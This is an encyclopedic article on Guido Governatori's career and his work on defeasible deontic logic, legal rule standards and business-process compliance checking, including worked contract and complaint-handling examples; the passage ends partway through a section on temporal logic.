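# Guido Governatori: career and work on defeasible deontic logic and norm compliance

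## Education, posts and roles in the research community

Guido Governatori is a logician and computer scientist who turns rules written for people, such as statutes, contracts and industry codes, into rules that a computer can reason with. He trained in Italy and has spent most of his career in Australia. His latest known post is professor of information and communication technology at Central Queensland University, where his staff profile gave that title in April 2026. The author database CSAuthors lists at least 335 papers by him between 1994 and 2025.

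### Rules that give way to other rules

Most of those papers draw on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and on defeasible logic. In defeasible logic, a reasoner draws conclusions from rules and withdraws a conclusion when a stronger or unanswered contrary rule applies. Defeasible deontic logic combines the two and adds duties that arise when someone violates another duty.

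A complaint to a phone company makes a good example. Under the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, a company must not close a customer's complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents (the code allows a few other routes as well). Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, a paper that Governatori co-wrote, use this clause as a test case. Slightly simplified, it becomes two rules, with [O] for obligation, [P] for permission and ¬ for "not":

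- *r₁*: complaint(x) ⇒ [O] ¬close(x)
- *r₂*: complaint(x), consent(x) ⇒ [P] close(x)

The premises of each rule are to the left of the arrow, and the conclusion is to the right. A third component, the superiority relation, specifies which of two conflicting rules prevails, and here *r₂* prevails over *r₁*. Proving that the company may close the complaint first requires a rule with that conclusion whose premises all hold. If the customer has consented, *r₂* is such a rule. The proof must then counter every rule for the opposite conclusion, either by showing that one of its premises fails or by producing an applicable rule that outranks it. The only opposing rule is *r₁*, which *r₂* outranks, so the company may close the complaint. Without the customer's consent, *r₂* does not apply, and the duty to keep the complaint open holds under *r₁*. If the customer has consented but there is no superiority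 relation, the two rules block each other and neither conclusion follows.

Here, learning that the customer consented removes a duty, which is how people ordinarily read a rule with an exception. In classical logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion.

The permission in *r₂* is strong because an explicit norm grants it. If the code had no rule about closing complaints, the company would have only a weak permission, meaning that nothing prohibits it from closing them. If the code also required a company that wrongly closes a complaint to reopen it and credit the customer's account, that requirement would be a compensatory obligation. It would come into force when the company violates the first duty, and fulfilling it would make up for the violation.

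In a 2009 book chapter, whose abstract appears on the researcher register Research Link Australia, Governatori defines compliance as "a relationship between two sets of specifications", one for carrying out a business process and the other for regulating the business. A process complies if every way of carrying it out obeys the rules. If the phone company's manual lets staff close a file after thirty days of silence, with no consent and no other ground in the code, the process does not comply, even if nobody has yet closed a file that way.

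### Bologna and the theorem prover KED

Governatori took a degree in philosophy at the University of Bologna in 1993. He told Soni and Joshi (2025), in *On AI, Legal Informatics, and Rule-Based Systems with Prof. Guido Governatori*, that it was mostly "a covert mathematics and law degree" and that he would not call himself a philosopher. He stayed at Bologna for a doctorate at the university's centre for legal informatics, and finished in 1997 with a thesis on "A formal model of normative reasoning", according to an early biography, the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Guido Governatori*.

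During his training, Governatori helped to build KED, a theorem prover for deontic logic, which he presented with Alberto Artosi and Paola Cattabriga in 1994. A theorem prover is a program that works out whether a formula holds by logic alone. Deontic logic complicates this task because "A is obligatory" does not depend on whether A is in fact true. In the standard treatment, "A is obligatory" means that A is true in every ideal world, where an ideal world is a possible state of affairs in which everyone does what they ought. "A is permitted" means that A is true in at least one ideal world.

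KED uses refutation to test claims such as "whatever is obligatory is also permitted", and it labels each formula with the world in which the formula is supposed to hold.

1. The prover supposes that the claim is false in some starting world: there, A is obligatory but not permitted.
2. Since A is obligatory, A is true in any ideal world. The prover writes down "A", with a label that stands for an arbitrary ideal world.
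3. Since A is not permitted, A is false in any ideal world. It writes down "not A", with another label of the same kind.
4. It tests whether the two labels can stand for the same world. If they can, "A" and "not A" collide there, the supposition collapses, and the claim is a theorem.

The proof depends on the fourth step. Standard deontic logic guarantees at least one ideal world, so the labels match and the proof succeeds. A weaker logic lacks that guarantee, so the labels don't match and the proof fails. This is the correct result, because if there were no ideal worlds, everything would be obligatory and nothing permitted. Under this design, moving from one logic to another therefore largely means changing the test for matching labels, while the rules for "and", "or" and "if" stay the same.

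Governatori continued to work on labelled proofs for some years. Philosophie.ch's *Guido Governatori* lists a 1996 paper on labelled proofs for modal logic (the wider family of logics of necessity and possibility) with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and a 1998 paper on identity in such logics. Antonino Rotolo, later a long-standing partner in the work on norms, was among the co-authors. In 1997 and 1998 Governatori was an academic visitor at Imperial College London. He worked there with the logician Dov Gabbay on labelled deductive systems, the general theory of proofs whose formulas carry labels, and applied them to "fibred" logics, which combine two or more logics into one.

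KED can establish what follows from the meaning of "ought", but it is limited for legal work because its underlying logic cannot represent a rule that holds unless an exception applies. In his next job, Governatori worked with a logic that can represent such rules.

### The Australian posts

From 1998 to 2000 Governatori was a research associate at Griffith University in Brisbane, where he worked with Grigoris Antoniou, David Billington and Michael Maher on a project on defeasible logic and regulations. The project, funded by the Australian Research Council, produced much of the theory that his later software relies on. He then held posts at two other Brisbane universities, first Queensland University of Technology and then the University of Queensland, according to Mälardalen University's *Guido Governatori*, which gives no dates for either. At the University of Queensland he was a lecturer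 in the School of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering and led two more Research Council projects, one on combining modal logics for systems of many software agents and the other on allocating resources in online service markets. He was still there in 2007, according to the title page of *Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance* (Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri, 2007), the paper that began his work on compliance.

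His next employer was NICTA (National ICT Australia), which the federal government backed from 2002 as a national centre for information technology research. In his undated slides, *NICTA in Brief*, Governatori counted five laboratories, 700 staff including 270 doctoral students, and a budget of about 90 million dollars a year from governments and industry. He moved there sometime between the 2007 paper and April 2012, when *TS News*, the news page of NICTA's Trustworthy Systems research group, announced that he had become associate editor of a computing journal. A preface he signed in Brisbane in October 2009 does not narrow the range, because NICTA ran its Queensland laboratory with the two universities where he had just worked.

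In May 2014 the government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016. Talks with CSIRO, the national science agency, led to a merger proposal in April 2015 and an agreement that August, according to the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union. The new body, Data61, combined NICTA with CSIRO's Digital Productivity team, according to UNSW's *Dr Liming Zhu*.

Governatori moved with the organisation from NICTA to Data61. A conference notice of March 2016 still placed him at NICTA, but by June he was listing Data61 as his affiliation on papers. In 2018 he was a senior principal researcher in charge of the Legal Informatics Research Team, according to Stanford Law School's *Guido Governatori*. CSIRO's *D61+LIVE 2019* (2019) lists him as group leader of Software Systems, a broader role that covered business processes and multi-agent systems as well as norms.

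It is not clear when he left Data61, but he had done so by February 2024, when he joined the Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University, in New South Wales, as a research fellow in responsible AI. The month comes from Charles Sturt University's *Guido Governatori*. There may have been a gap between the two jobs, because Research Link Australia lists his current organisation as "independent researcher", using data from ORCID, a registry where academics keep their own records. That entry is clearly out of date, but it was probably right at some point between 2019 and 2024.

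Governatori was a professor at Central Queensland University by 8 February 2025, while he still held the Charles Sturt fellowship. Horner and colleagues give both affiliations for him in June of that year. Central Queensland University now lists Charles Sturt among the universities where he has worked, which suggests that the fellowship has ended, though the list has no dates.

### Conferences, journals and a standard

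Governatori has helped run most of the few conferences that bring together the small field of law and logic. He was an ordinary member of the executive committee of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) for two terms, 2012–2013 and 2014–2015, according to IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees*. The association's main meeting is ICAIL, an international conference on computer models of legal reasoning and software for legal work. In March 2016, IAAIL announced him as program chair of the next edition, responsible for choosing the papers (IAAIL, 2016). The conference took place in London in June 2017, and he and the conference chair, Keppens, edited the *Proceedings of the 16th edition of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (Keppens and Governatori, 2017).

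He had done the same job for JURIX, the annual conference on legal knowledge and information systems, which met in Rotterdam in December 2009. The committee accepted 15 full papers and 6 short ones from 34 submissions, which came from 15 countries (Governatori, 2009, *Legal Knowledge and Information Systems*). His preface divided the topics into traditional ones, such as document management and case-based reasoning, and new ones, which included two of his own subjects, regulatory compliance and normative multi-agent systems (groups of software agents subject to norms). One of the two tutorials was on business process compliance.

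Governatori and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor edited the proceedings of DEON 2010, the biennial conference on deontic logic, where logicians meet computer scientists and philosophers who study norms. He has also been active in a different community, centred on RuleML, a family of formats for exchanging rules between computer systems. He co-edited the volume for its 2009 symposium and later worked on its 2022 conference. "Introduction to the Special Issue on Logic Rules and Reasoning" (Governatori and Turhan 2025), written with Anni-Yasmin Turhan, introduces a journal issue of selected papers from the 2022 conference.

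Governatori is largely responsible for the link between RuleML and law. He told Soni and Joshi that LegalRuleML, an international standard for writing legal rules that software can process, goes back to a paper he published in 2005. An article he published in June of that year fits that description. In it, he showed that RuleML could not express the deontic and defeasible aspects of contracts, and extended it to do so. Monica Palmirani of Bologna and others then joined the effort, and Governatori became co-chair of the committee in charge of the standard at OASIS, an industry standards body. LegalRuleML is independent of any one programming language, so an agency can write its rules once and choose the reasoning software later.

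His profile lists three current journal posts. He is editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Computational Law and Legal Technology*, handles papers on norms and agents for *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, and co-edits the Deontic Logic Corner, a section of the *Journal of Logic and Computation*.

### Awards

Governatori was most likely a finalist for the Australian Computer Society's 2015 ICT Researcher of the Year award, although two university profiles give the impression that he won. Central Queensland University lists a "Gold Award, Australian Computer Society 2015 ICT Researcher of the Year", and Charles Sturt University lists a gold award for "Computer Scientist of the Year". In the society's official list of winners, ACS (2015), the ICT Researcher of the Year is Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher who was also at NICTA, and there is no category for computer scientist of the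 year. The society honoured some fifty finalists at the event, and those who did not win a category received "Gold Disruptor" awards, according to its magazine, Information Age (2015), which would explain the word "gold" in both profiles.

His two largest awards are Test of Time awards from the International Conference on Business Process Management (BPM), the main research meeting on how organisations design and run their procedures. The award recognises an influential paper from roughly a decade earlier. Governatori shared it in 2017 for the 2007 compliance paper, and in 2025 for a 2016 paper he wrote with Ingo Weber, Xiwei Xu, Régis Riveret, Alexander Ponomarev and Jan Mendling.

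When a manufacturer, a carrier and a buyer share one process, each has reason to doubt the others' records, so they usually agree on a single party to control and monitor it. In the technical report version of *Using Blockchain to Enable Untrusted Business Process Monitoring and Execution*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed instead using a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. Their method translates a diagram of the process into a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract tracks which steps are complete. According to Weber's later lecture slides, *Business Process Execution*, it accepts a message only if that message is due at the current step and comes from the participant in the right role. For instance, a carrier could not report a delivery before the manufacturer had handed over the goods. The contract can also hold a payment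 in escrow and release it when the process reaches the agreed point.

For the evaluation in *Untrusted business process monitoring and execution using blockchain* (2016), the team created more than 500 smart contracts and ran over 8,000 transactions. The Technical University of Munich calls the solution groundbreaking (TUM, 2025), though one may discount this praise a little because Weber is now a professor there. The paper is something of an outlier in Governatori's work, since the smart contract checks the order of steps and the identity of senders, a much narrower matter than whether a process obeys the law.

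His remaining awards are for single papers. He won best paper at a 2008 workshop on normative multi-agent systems and at the 2010 RuleML symposium, and best student paper at JURIX 2016 with Alessandra Malerba.

### The end of Data61

In April 2026 CSIRO told staff that it would merge Data61 with its Manufacturing unit to form a new research unit named Technology, expected to start in May. A CSIRO spokesperson confirmed the plan to the news site InnovationAus, which reported it on 30 April, and said the merger would "strengthen collaboration, innovation pathways and better coordinate external engagement". The CSIRO Staff Association said the decision scrapped Data61 after two years of "shadow cuts". By the union's count, about 120 people had left since July 2024, including 59 who resigned and 42 whose fixed-term contracts CSIRO did not renew; early-career researchers were the largest group.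 The spokesperson would not confirm the total, but the union says CSIRO admitted it in November 2025, hours before a Senate hearing. Governatori was not among the 120 because he had started at Charles Sturt five months before the period counted.

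## Theorems with Antoniou, Billington, Maher and Rotolo

Donald Nute developed defeasible logic over several years, before Governatori worked on it, and designed it for efficient computation. David Billington proved in 1993 that the logic is coherent, meaning that no statement can be both proved and proved unprovable. Billington, Grigoris Antoniou and Michael Maher published a paper on simplifying its rule sets in 1998, the year Governatori arrived at Griffith. Governatori worked with these three to prove theorems connecting the logic to other formal systems. He and Antonino Rotolo of Bologna extended it to cover duties, permissions and changes in the law.

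### The rules and the conditions for a proof

Take a contract under which a buyer must pay within 30 days of an invoice, a late payer owes interest, and a buyer who disputes the goods may hold the money back. Leave the interest aside for now and treat "payment is due" as an ordinary statement. The contract can then illustrate all five ingredients of the logic:

- Facts are beyond argument. Here, the seller has issued a tax invoice.
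- Strict rules (→) have no exceptions. *s₁*: taxInvoice → invoice.
- Defeasible rules (⇒) are the kind in the phone-complaint example. *s₂*: invoice ⇒ due, and *s₃*: disputed ⇒ ¬due.
- Defeaters (⤳) can block a conclusion but never support one. *s₄*: query ⤳ ¬due. An unanswered query about the invoice is reason enough not to conclude that payment is due, but it does not show that payment is not due.
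- The superiority relation here is *s₃* > *s₂*, which means that *s₃* prevails.

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic* (2001), give the conditions for a defeasible proof in full. A statement is provable if it follows from facts and strict rules alone. Otherwise it needs an applicable rule in its favour and an answer to every opposing rule, as in the phone complaint, with three refinements:

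1. The opposite statement must demonstrably not follow from facts and strict rules alone.
2. The opposing rules include defeaters, but a defeater can neither support the statement nor answer an attack on it.
3. An opposing rule drops out only if one of its premises is demonstrably unprovable. It is not enough that nobody has proved the premise.

Suppose there is no dispute and no query. *s₁* yields "invoice", so *s₂* applies. No fact or rule supports "disputed" or "query", so both are demonstrably unprovable, and *s₃* and *s₄* do not apply. No strict rule leads to "not due" either, so payment is due. If the buyer disputes the goods, *s₃* applies and outranks *s₂*, so payment is not due. If the buyer has only sent a query, *s₄* blocks "due" without supporting "not due", so neither is provable.

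One rule can support a conclusion while another defeats an attack on it, so rules can defeat attacks as a team. Suppose the seller relies on an invoice and a signed delivery note, and the buyer on late delivery and a missing certificate. Payment is due as long as each of the buyer's reasons ranks below one of the seller's, even if neither of the seller's reasons outranks both of the buyer's.

### Doing without priorities

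Contract drafters often write "subject to clause 7", so a logic for contracts should have a superiority relation, which sets priorities between rules. The main theorem of *Representation Results* is that this relation adds convenience but no expressive power. For every theory (a set of facts, rules and priorities) whose priorities contain no cycle, there is another with the same conclusions and no facts, defeaters or priorities.

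The four authors also showed how to construct it. In the contract, ordinary rules take the place of *s₃* > *s₂*. They use a new statement, inferior(*s*), which means that a stronger rule has displaced *s*. Without the query rule, and slightly simplified, the result is:

- invoice ⇒ ¬inferior(*s₂*), and ¬inferior(*s₂*) ⇒ due
- disputed ⇒ ¬inferior(*s₃*), and ¬inferior(*s₃*) ⇒ ¬due
- ¬inferior(*s₃*) ⇒ inferior(*s₂*)

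If the buyer disputes the goods, nothing contradicts ¬inferior(*s₃*), so it is provable. One applicable rule now supports inferior(*s₂*) and another opposes it. Neither outranks the other, so they block each other. This blocks the derivation of "due" but not that of "not due", just as the priority did. The full construction needs two such statements per rule, because a defeater can block a rule but cannot restore the conclusion that the rule was blocking.

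However, if the contract contains *s₂* and *s₃*, and a later amendment consists only of the priority between them, no method can translate the amendment by itself and leave the contract as it stands. The four authors proved that this holds for any possible translation, not just theirs.

In practice, a programmer can build a reasoner for the simple core and translate everything else into it. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001), which he wrote alone, Maher showed that a computer can find all the conclusions of a theory without variables in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The algorithm first removes defeaters and priorities by the group's method, then works by deletion. Once it proves "invoice", it deletes "invoice" from the premises of every rule. Once it shows that "disputed" cannot be proved, it deletes every rule with that premise. It never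 needs to delete a symbol twice, so a contract twice as long takes roughly twice the work. In default logic, an older system for reasoning with exceptions, the same kind of cautious inference is co-NP-hard even for very simple theories, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Maher's proof of linear complexity covers only propositional theories. A real contract rule has variables, such as "for any buyer and any invoice", so the proof applies only after someone has written out every instance. With 1,000 buyers and 10,000 invoices, one rule over both becomes ten million. For a related variant of the logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity for propositional theories but exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. Maher also reported that the translation step multiplies rules and makes the constant factor large. His result concerns one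 fixed set of facts, and checking every route through a business process is a separate problem.

### A link to logic programming

By the early 2000s defeasible logic had fast software but no firm link to mainstream work on exceptions, especially logic programming, in which programs consist of rules and "not" means "not provable". In 1999 Maher and Governatori had defined defeasible proof in a meta-program, a short logic program that takes any defeasible theory as its data. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues built on this in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* (2006), which worked out when the meta-program and the logic give the same conclusions.

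Their answer depends on how one reads "not". A common reading uses stable models, which are sets of statements that the program's rules exactly reproduce if everything outside the set counts as false. Every defeasibly provable statement is in all stable models of the program. The converse holds if no statement depends on itself through a chain of rules, but can fail otherwise.

Suppose the contract treats goods as disputed if the buyer withholds payment, and the buyer's policy is to withhold payment if goods are disputed. Nobody has complained or withheld anything. The only stable model contains neither "disputed" nor "withheld", so payment is due. In defeasible logic, showing that "disputed" is unprovable requires first showing that "withheld" is unprovable, which in turn requires showing that "disputed" is unprovable. Because of this circularity, *s₃* is never discarded, and "due" can be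 neither proved nor shown to be unprovable.

Kunen semantics, a reading with a third value for "unknown", matches the logic exactly in every case, including loops. A programmer can therefore use the theorem to decide which reading to choose and to see where the popular one will give extra answers. Maher and Governatori had also defined a variant that detects such loops, but it takes more computation.

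### Arguments, and an objection about doubt

Lawyers are more likely to think in arguments than in logic programs. Governatori and Maher (2000), in *An Argumentation-Theoretic Characterization of Defeasible Logic*, began to restate the logic in terms of arguments, and the full group of four completed the work. They followed Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation, in which one lists the arguments, records which attack which, and accepts those that can be defended. In their version, an argument is a chain of rules, such as the one from the tax invoice to "due".

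Governatori, Maher and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, did this for two versions of the logic that differ in how they treat unresolved doubt. Suppose the buyer's records show that the buyer disputed the goods, the seller's records show the contrary, and neither set of records is better evidence. Then neither "disputed" nor its opposite is provable. In the standard version, called *ambiguity blocking*, this doubt does not carry over to payment. Rule *s₃* lacks its premise, so payment is due. In the *ambiguity propagating* version, the argument from the alleged dispute still counts against payment, so "due" is not provable. The paper's semantics for the blocking version was the first ambiguity blocking semantics in Dung's style.

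Blocking is also the part of the approach most open to objection from its rivals. Prakken (2010), in *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, likewise builds arguments from strict and defeasible rules, but evaluates them with Dung's own semantics. Under the most cautious of these, the grounded semantics, doubt propagates. From this perspective, blocking seems to let a lack of proof create an entitlement. If the evidence that a defendant was responsible for a crime is evenly balanced, then with blocking throughout, responsibility is not provable, so the defendant is not guilty. Under a rule that compensates people who are not guilty, the defendant is then owed money. The acquittal is right, but nobody has established the innocence that would justify the payment.

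Governatori and Maher use this case in *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) and reply that neither treatment of doubt suits every question. In their system, whoever writes a rule can attach a standard of proof to each premise. If the compensation rule requires that "not guilty" be provable even when doubt propagates, evenly balanced evidence leads to acquittal without compensation. This answers the objection, but someone must still choose a standard for each premise, and statutes often do not specify one.

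### Duties that make up for other duties

The work with Rotolo brings back the interest. Let "pay" mean payment within 30 days and "payLate" mean later payment with interest. One way to write the contract uses two separate duties:

- invoice ⇒ [O] pay
- [O] pay, ¬pay ⇒ [O] payLate

A buyer who pays on day 40 with interest has violated the duty to pay on time, so the case as a whole counts as non-compliant, even though the contract provides for exactly this. In "Logic of Violations" (2006), Governatori and Rotolo introduced an operator, ⊗, that puts both duties in one rule:

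- invoice ⇒ [O] pay ⊗ payLate

This makes late payment with interest a compensatory obligation. The buyer who pays on day 40 now complies, but to a lower degree than one who paid on time. The 2006 paper also gives inference rules for building such chains from clauses scattered through a text.

The ⊗ operator suits interest better than punishment. In *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) apply it to Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act, which forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a penalty of 2,000 civil penalty units. Their encoding places the penalty after the prohibition in a ⊗ chain, so a lender who trades without a licence and pays the penalty counts as compliant to a lower degree. A regulator would probably dispute that. The encoder has to make a legal judgement about whether a sanction is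 a price or a punishment before applying the logic.

### Three ways to permit

The same paper, written with Francesco Olivieri and Simone Scannapieco and published as a journal article in 2013, contains Governatori and Rotolo's fullest treatment of permission. The buyer's right to withhold payment for disputed goods shows why permission must be represented carefully. If *s₃* became "disputed ⇒ [O] ¬pay", it would defeat the duty to pay, but it would also forbid the buyer to pay, which nobody intended.

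One alternative is a defeater, disputed ⤳ [O] ¬pay, which cancels the duty to pay without creating another duty. Another is an explicit permissive rule, disputed ⇒ [P] ¬pay. Both express strong permission, and both conflict only with duties, since a permission to pay and a permission not to pay can both hold. Weak permission holds if the duty to refrain from the act is not provable.

Permissive rules can rank permissions, which defeaters cannot do. Under the US Copyright Act, the owner of an infringed work is entitled to actual damages, or may choose statutory damages instead. The paper represents this with a second operator, ⊙, as actualDamages ⊙ statutoryDamages. A ⊗ chain moves to its next element when someone violates a duty, but nobody can violate a permission, so a ⊙ chain does so when a contrary duty rules out the preferred option. The extended logic's conclusions can still be computed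 in linear time.

A rival school studies the same distinction in input/output logic, where norms take situations as input and give duties as output. In *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) extend this logic's account of permission to the whole family of input/output systems.

### Repeal and annulment

How a law changes affects what people owe. Suppose the interest clause comes from a statute that the legislature repealed on 1 July, when the buyer was already late. Repeal normally affects only the future, so the buyer still owes the interest that accrued in June. If a court annuls the statute instead, the clause is treated as never having been valid, and the buyer normally doesn't owe the June interest either.

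In "Changing Legal Systems" (2010), Governatori and Rotolo first tried to capture this with belief revision, the standard theory of how to remove a statement from a body of beliefs. They concluded that it does not work, because deleting the clause from a list of rules does not record when the deletion takes effect. They instead attached two timelines to the rules. One applies within a given version of the legal system and fixes when a duty holds, for example that interest accrues through June. The other tracks changes from one version of the system to the next. Repeal changes the versions from 1 July onwards and leaves earlier effects in place, while annulment also removes the clause and its effects from the past.

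### When two duties collide

The definition of weak permission can cause problems when two duties conflict. If a court orders the buyer not to pay the seller, and nothing ranks the order above or below the contract, the duty to pay and the duty not to pay block each other, so neither is provable. By the 2012 definition, the buyer is then weakly permitted to pay and weakly permitted not to. If another clause requires any buyer who may withhold payment to deposit the money with a third party, the weak permission not to pay could trigger that requirement.

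In *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, Governatori (2024) proved that several of the most widely used semantics cannot produce this result. The duty to pay attacks the permission to withhold, and the duty to pay and the court order attack each other. Since each of these arguments is attacked, the grounded semantics accepts none of them. Stable semantics gives two sets of accepted arguments, one with the permission to pay and the other with the permission to withhold. Neither permission is in both sets, so a cautious reasoner accepts neither. The well-founded semantics for logic programs fails in the same way. None of these semantics therefore captures weak permission when it is defined as the absence of a contrary duty.

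Governatori's example is the *Sea Watch 3*, a rescue ship in the Mediterranean. In 2019 maritime law required it to help vessels in distress, while an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in certain waters. In his version, a ship that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear. A crew that stays in the area therefore breaks the law only if the conflict creates a weak permission not to assist.

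No theorem can settle which of these is right. The 2024 result is that a certain definition and certain semantics are incompatible, which no court decision can change. The crew's obligations depend on the norms themselves. An Italian tribunal held that maritime law prevailed in this case, which amounts to adding a priority that removes the conflict. Scholars of maritime law continued to debate the point.

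Governatori and Rotolo, in *Deontic Argumentation* (2025), close the gap by returning to the argumentation semantics that Governatori had built with Maher. They separate "imaginary" arguments, which support weak permissions, from "natural" ones, which rest on facts and rules. A natural argument fails as soon as an attacker's premises are all accepted, even if the attacker fails too. An imaginary argument succeeds once every argument for the contrary duty has failed. In the contract, the arguments for the duty to pay and for the court order make each other fail, so both weak permissions succeed and the buyer must deposit the money.

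The pair's work on judicial permission, also from 2025, applies the idea to trials, where the two sides carry different burdens of proof. Italian criminal procedure provides for acquittal when the facts do not amount to a crime. For example, a public officer who signs a forged document commits an offence only if the officer knows it is forged. No rule grants permission to sign in ignorance. On Governatori and Rotolo's account, such signing is weakly permitted, and it takes argument at trial to establish that the prohibition does not cover it.

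## Compliance software and case studies at NICTA and Data61

Companies usually design their processes to improve performance, which often conflicts with the controls that regulations and standards require. By 2007, some of the largest scandals in corporate history had made these controls a pressing concern. In "Modeling Control Objectives for Business Process Compliance" (2007), Sadiq, Governatori and Namiri described the technical and organisational problems and addressed one of them. They wrote control objectives in a specialised modal logic and gave a procedure for displaying them on the process diagram, so that designers could see both together. Their example was purchase-to-pay, the process that runs from ordering goods to paying the supplier, where a control might forbid staff to approve their own orders.

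In *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, Governatori (2014) calls this approach compliance by design. An analyst adds information to the process model, and a program checks the model against the rules before anyone uses the process. Governatori contrasts this with two other approaches, in which auditors or automated checks look for breaches after the event, or a company limits the damage once a breach comes to light. He argues that both are hard to sustain because laws and processes keep changing, and hard-coded checks accumulate until they are very difficult to maintain.

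Such a program needs a fast reasoner. In *The making of SPINdle*, Lam and Governatori (2009) presented SPINdle, an open-source Java program that computes the conclusions of defeasible theories, including those with over a million rules. It also handles modal versions of the logic, which add operators such as "obligatory", and other software can use it as a component.

### When a duty counts as broken

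To check a process, a program must know when each duty begins, when it ends and what would violate it. Governatori sorted duties accordingly, with examples from statutes and from the 2012 edition of the telecommunications code:

- A *punctual* obligation applies at a single step. If a customer complains by phone, the company must acknowledge the complaint immediately.
- An *achievement* obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline. The company has two working days to acknowledge a complaint sent by email.
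- A *maintenance* obligation must hold the whole time it is in force. While the company is investigating an unresolved complaint, it must not take credit management action over the disputed amount.

Some achievement obligations are *preemptive*, which means that they can be fulfilled before they take effect. Australia's anti-money-laundering law, for example, requires a report on some movements of cash at any time before the cash moves. The obligation to acknowledge a complaint is non-preemptive, since nobody can acknowledge one before receiving it. An obligation is *perdurant* if it survives its own violation. A company that misses the two-day deadline has broken the code but still has to acknowledge the complaint.

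### A Regorous check, step by step

Regorous, the compliance checker that Governatori's team built at NICTA, applies these distinctions to whole processes. Take the phone company again. Staff receive a complaint, investigate it, and close it either with the customer's consent or after thirty days without a reply. In some of the cases without a reply, a later review reopens the file and credits the customer's account. Suppose also that the code treats reopening and crediting as compensation for a wrongful closure. The check then runs as follows:

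1. An analyst annotates each task with its effects. "Receive" has the effect *complaint*, "obtain consent" has *consent*, "close" has *close*, and "reopen and credit" has *¬close* and *credit*.
2. Regorous generates the traces, which are the possible sequences of tasks. Here there are three: closure with consent, closure after silence, and closure after silence followed by reopening.
3. It goes through one trace task by task and accumulates the effects. A new effect replaces any earlier one that it contradicts, so reopening the file removes *close*.
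4. At each task it passes the accumulated effects to SPINdle, which returns the obligations that come into force. Here, that is the duty to keep the complaint open, unless the customer has consented.
5. It adds the new obligations to those carried over from the previous task, and works out which are fulfilled, violated or still pending. For each violation, it looks for compensation.
6. It repeats this for every trace and reports the traces, tasks and rules involved in any problem.

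The trace with consent contains no violation. Closure after silence violates the duty to keep the complaint open, and nothing makes up for it. In the third trace, reopening and crediting compensate for the violation, so Governatori calls that trace weakly compliant. The process as a whole fails because of the second trace. It is still partially compliant, since it is possible to carry it out without breaking the code. (Confusingly, the 2014 paper also uses "weakly compliant" for a process with at least one compliant trace.)

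The check depends on the annotations as much as on the logic. If the analyst forgets to record that a task closes the complaint, Regorous will find no violation at that task, no matter how well the code is encoded.

### The telecommunications trial

The best documented test of Regorous took place in May and June 2012, a few months before a new edition of the telecommunications code took effect. Operators would have to attest to their compliance every year from April 2013. Governatori's team encoded the section on complaint handling by hand, which has about 100 clauses and relies on about 120 defined terms. The encoding has 223 atomic propositions and 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms. It contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual obligations. The superiority relation has only seven entries.

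The industry partner, an operator subject to the code, had no formal process models. Its experts knew the code but had never used process modelling, and they drew the models with the researchers. Regorous found several areas where the existing processes would breach the new code. The partner already knew about some of them, but others were new to its business analysts and, according to the 2014 paper, were genuine problems that the company had to fix. The team then corrected the processes and designed a few new ones that the code required.

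This produced six annotated models, five of them small enough to check in seconds. The largest has 41 tasks and 12 decision points, and its longest path without loops has 22 tasks. Checking it took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

The trial is good evidence that the method can handle a real code and find problems that informed staff had overlooked. It provides little evidence of what Regorous misses, because the paper does not compare the tool's findings with an independent legal audit. The account also comes from the tool's developer and covers one company and one section of one code.

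### Use outside the research group

Five years later, Data61 was still using a trial to present Regorous. Interviewed for *Taking the nation's lead on cyber research* (Cubbage, 2017), Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, cited a "successful trial with an ISP" on complaint handling, probably the 2012 study. By then Data61 wanted to publish laws as an open database of logic rules that other firms could use to build compliance software.

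The plan was called Regulation as a Platform, and it used defeasible deontic logic. According to Computerworld's *Regulation as a platform*, from June 2017, it applied to prescriptive rules, which an organisation either meets or does not. Hanlen, who explained the project to the magazine, thought that about 50 to 60 per cent of legislation could take that form. Computerworld also reported pilots with government agencies. Data61 had launched PermitMe, a guide for new businesses, with the tax office. It was also working with the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC and the Department of Finance, and was encoding parts of the National Construction Code in a two-year project with the Australian Building Codes Board.

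In slides titled *Digital legislation*, Governatori estimated from an experiment by his group that digital legislation could save up to 30 per cent of compliance costs, or about 5 per cent of GDP. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment, so the figure is best read as an aspiration.

The clearest claim of commercial use comes from Realta Logic, a company that sells digital models of regulation. InnovationAus' *Can we build a regulatory digital twin?* reports that the company has deployed such models for the finance sector and for meat exports, and that the models build on Data61's work. However, Realta Logic's chief executive co-wrote the article, and it does not mention Regorous.

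SPINdle's reuse has been more visible, because programmers have rewritten it in other languages. *Spindle* is a Racket version, and Spindle-Rust is based on that version. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* (2021) applies the logic to health services. There is good evidence that others have reused the ideas and the reasoner, but none that a company or agency has used Regorous routinely.

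### The dispute over temporal logic

Several rival compliance checkers use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of what happens over time that engineers have long used to verify hardware and software. Its two main operators are G ("always from now on") and F ("now or at some later time"). In *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), Governatori argued that LTL might be unsuitable for norms. A software constraint must hold, but people can violate a duty, and the law then sets out what follows.

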